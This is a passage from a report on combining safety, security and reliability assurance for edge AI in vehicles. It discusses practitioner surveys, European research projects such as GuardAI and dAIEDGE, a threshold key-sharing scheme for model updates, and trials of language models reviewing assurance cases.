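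The interviewees worked on tasks such as fraud detection, recommendations and video streaming, and none gave vehicles or medical devices as their field. Their habits could still cause trouble in the factory. Several retrain their models on a fixed schedule, or once they have enough new data, because they find drift too hard to detect reliably. One retrains after finding 50 good examples of fake documents. This is convenient for an online service, but on the vehicle each retraining would reopen G2.1 and the claims above it.

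### Which explanations fit the evidence?

The most obvious explanation is that separate professions handle the concerns. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that silos between the safety and security communities cause important knowledge to be lost when AI developers borrow their methods. Developers adopt failure tables, threat scoring, bug bounties or red teaming without the larger process in which each method makes sense. For instance, a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, can show that a flaw exists, but a month without reports does not show that no flaws remain.

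Most safety practitioners in the 2017 survey already thought the lack of collaboration was hazardous, so ignorance of the problem is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Those who still don't collaborate may lack the time, the budget or an instruction to do so.

That instruction would usually come from a customer or a regulator. Twelve of the 19 people Diemert and colleagues interviewed named compliance as a reason for preparing an assurance case. One said that the case exists mainly because a standard or contract requires it. The AI practitioners surveyed by Wang and colleagues also agreed, averaging 4.24 out of 5, that compliance turns legal duties into priorities for a model. The main automotive standards do not require a combined case, so a company that only wants to comply has little reason to write one.

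Lack of demand for joint evidence seems the best-supported explanation. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which also covers malicious attacks, will partly test this explanation when it starts to apply in January 2027. If manufacturers then start producing joint evidence, the lack of a requirement was probably a large part of the problem. Professional habits or cost may matter more if manufacturers only attach a security report to an unchanged safety case.

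Past accidents have created little demand for analysing safety and security together. Before their survey, Gleirscher and Nyokabi examined more than 370 accident and incident reports from aviation, road and rail, published between 2000 and 2016. None listed an IT security problem as a root cause. But many of the reports said little about less obvious causes, so investigators could have missed an attack. A manager who sees no attacks in the accident record may still find it hard to justify a joint analysis.

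Suppliers' secrecy may also help explain why practice treats the concerns separately, but the practitioner studies offer little evidence of how much it matters. If a chip maker won't disclose how its accelerator shares memory, the vehicle's engineers cannot fully justify claiming that the guard is isolated from the detector.

Information can also get lost when no one is keeping it secret. Wang and colleagues found that AI teams often package a model and give other engineers an interface for using it, while platform specialists handle deployment and scaling. This works well for a recommendation service in the cloud, where the platform can start another server when demand rises. An edge device cannot add servers, and the person who understands the model may never see that running it overheats the device's board.

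Cost is likely to burden small firms more, because much of the work is the same however many devices they sell. If a joint case takes 1,000 hours, a manufacturer that sells 40 vehicles spends 25 hours on each, while one that sells 4,000 spends 15 minutes. In the 2017 survey, 36% of respondents said economic factors often strongly influence how people handle hazards, and 48% said this happens rarely or occasionally. The survey did not compare small firms with large ones on this point.

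Two separate assurance cases can cost more than one, so cost alone does not explain why companies keep the concerns apart. A single timing test with every protection running could serve the safety, security and reliability teams, but the team that pays for it may not be the one that saves money. When budgets are separate, each team has a reason to test only what it needs.

### What European research projects delivered

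Public research money could pay for joint work that no single team wants to fund. Several European projects on edge and embedded AI list safety, security and reliability among their aims, but their published results so far are mostly separate components.

REBECCA is developing a European chip platform for edge AI. It promises design tools that account for cost, performance, energy, safety and security from the start, and plans to address ISO 26262 and DO-178C, a standard for aviation software. The progress report in CORDIS's *Reconfigurable Heterogeneous Highly Parallel Processing Platform for safe and secure AI* covers the year to July 2025. By then, the partners had developed AI and security accelerators, improved an intrusion detection module and tested communication between chips. These components can contribute to a joint assessment of safety, security, performance and power, but the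 report gives no results from one because the evaluation depends on the integrated platform, which was due in the following period.

GuardAI, which runs until September 2027, aims to support the future certification of edge AI. Savva and colleagues report promising techniques for individual problems, including one that removes adversarial changes from an image before the model processes it. Their compressed version of this technique runs up to 60 times faster than the standard method and raised accuracy under strong attacks from 55.7% to 74.3%.

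Another GuardAI technique combines an ordinary camera with an infrared one. On clean images, the average precision of object detection was 39.87% with the ordinary camera and 53.31% with both. Adding noise lowered the scores to 16.23% and 20.89%. The researchers call this an adversarial test, but the noise was random and imitated a degraded sensor, so the result is evidence about reliability more than security.

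dAIEDGE brought together 36 partners from 12 countries between 2023 and 2026. Pagani, Cano and colleagues, in *dAIEDGE*, report on hardware reliability and security separately. The reliability researchers flipped bits in language models that convert text into numbers and found that one part of the attention layers was especially sensitive. The security researchers developed, among other things, a safer way to send new models to devices over the air.

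In that update scheme, each device holds only a share of the decryption key and needs help from t − 1 nearby devices to unlock a new model. With a larger t, an attacker has to break into more devices to recover the key. But a vehicle also needs more neighbours within range before it can install an update. Suppose five other vehicles are nearby and each responds with a probability of 90%, independently of the rest. The chance that a vehicle can unlock the update is then

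- 99.95% with t = 3,
- 91.9% with t = 5, and
- 59% with t = 6.

A security team that considered only stolen keys would choose t = 6, and about two in five attempts to install an urgent patch would fail. A joint assessment would set minimum levels for both key protection and update success. The project has the partners and test equipment for such work, including a remote laboratory where users can run models on many kinds of board. However, Pagani and colleagues do not present a combined assurance case.

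The TEACHING project held an expert workshop on dependability at a conference on computer safety, reliability and security. *Insides to Trustworthy AI-based Embedded Systems* (2024) reports that experts from different fields developed a shared understanding and concluded that assuring the dependability of AI systems was still unresolved, with no single solution for every case. Even when specialists understand one another, a manufacturer still needs a worked example to follow.

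In a modest project, partners could choose a single device, freeze one version of its model, and publish the hazard analysis, attack tests, fault tests and timing measurements together with the argument that connects them. This would probably advance joint assurance more than another accelerator would, even if all the techniques were already familiar.

### Can AI write the assurance case?

AI tools might make joint cases practical. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). Writing and maintaining a large case by hand can take months. Researchers have already used language models to generate assurance cases and to look for defeaters.

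Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could review cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, put the rules into prompts, and tried GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on how coherent, useful and informative its reviews were. But the models' reviews sometimes contained made-up information or comments too general to help, so the researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

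All four models are now far behind the best available, so these results are a poor guide to what AI can do at the end of 2026. A more useful test would be to plant known errors in a case, such as a timing measurement taken before an encryption change, and count how many a current model finds.

*The Competence Shadow* (2026) notes that some firms claim AI reduces certification effort by 60–80%. Whether that is realistic depends on what the effort consists of. Suppose the vehicle's case takes 2,000 hours, of which 300 go into writing and reviewing the argument and 1,700 into trials, measurements and analysis. If AI saves 80% of the writing and reviewing, the total falls by 240 hours, or 12%. To save 60%, AI would have to take over much of the testing and analysis as well. It could help design attacks or search recorded images for misses, but braking trials with a full load would take as long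 as before.

AI may be more useful for connecting the specialists' work than for producing text. A model that can read all the vehicle's documents could flag that the timing measurements used the old encryption and suggest the missing link between the detector's speed and the flooding claim. The factory would have to restrict access to the model, as it would to any confidential security report.

AI assistance can also make work worse. *The Competence Shadow* cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which it lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The result may not apply to safety engineers, and better models can handle more tasks, but engineers still have to recognise when a task is too hard for the model. The paper defines four ways to divide safety work between people and AI, and derives theoretical conditions under which the AI's help does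 no harm. Companies would still have to test these on real analyses. A team could list the hazards itself before looking at the AI's list, so that the AI's suggestions do not narrow its thinking.

A well-written case can also create false confidence. Diemert and colleagues interviewed a practitioner whose organisation had produced safety cases for several releases of its product. When the staff began to look systematically for reasons the cases might be wrong, they found about 25 problems, roughly a dozen of them hard to fix. If AI reduces the work of writing a case, the factory could put the effort saved into this kind of challenge. It should use people or a substantially different model, because a model that reviews its own argument may miss the same problem twice, much as the detector and the scanner can both miss a person in steam.
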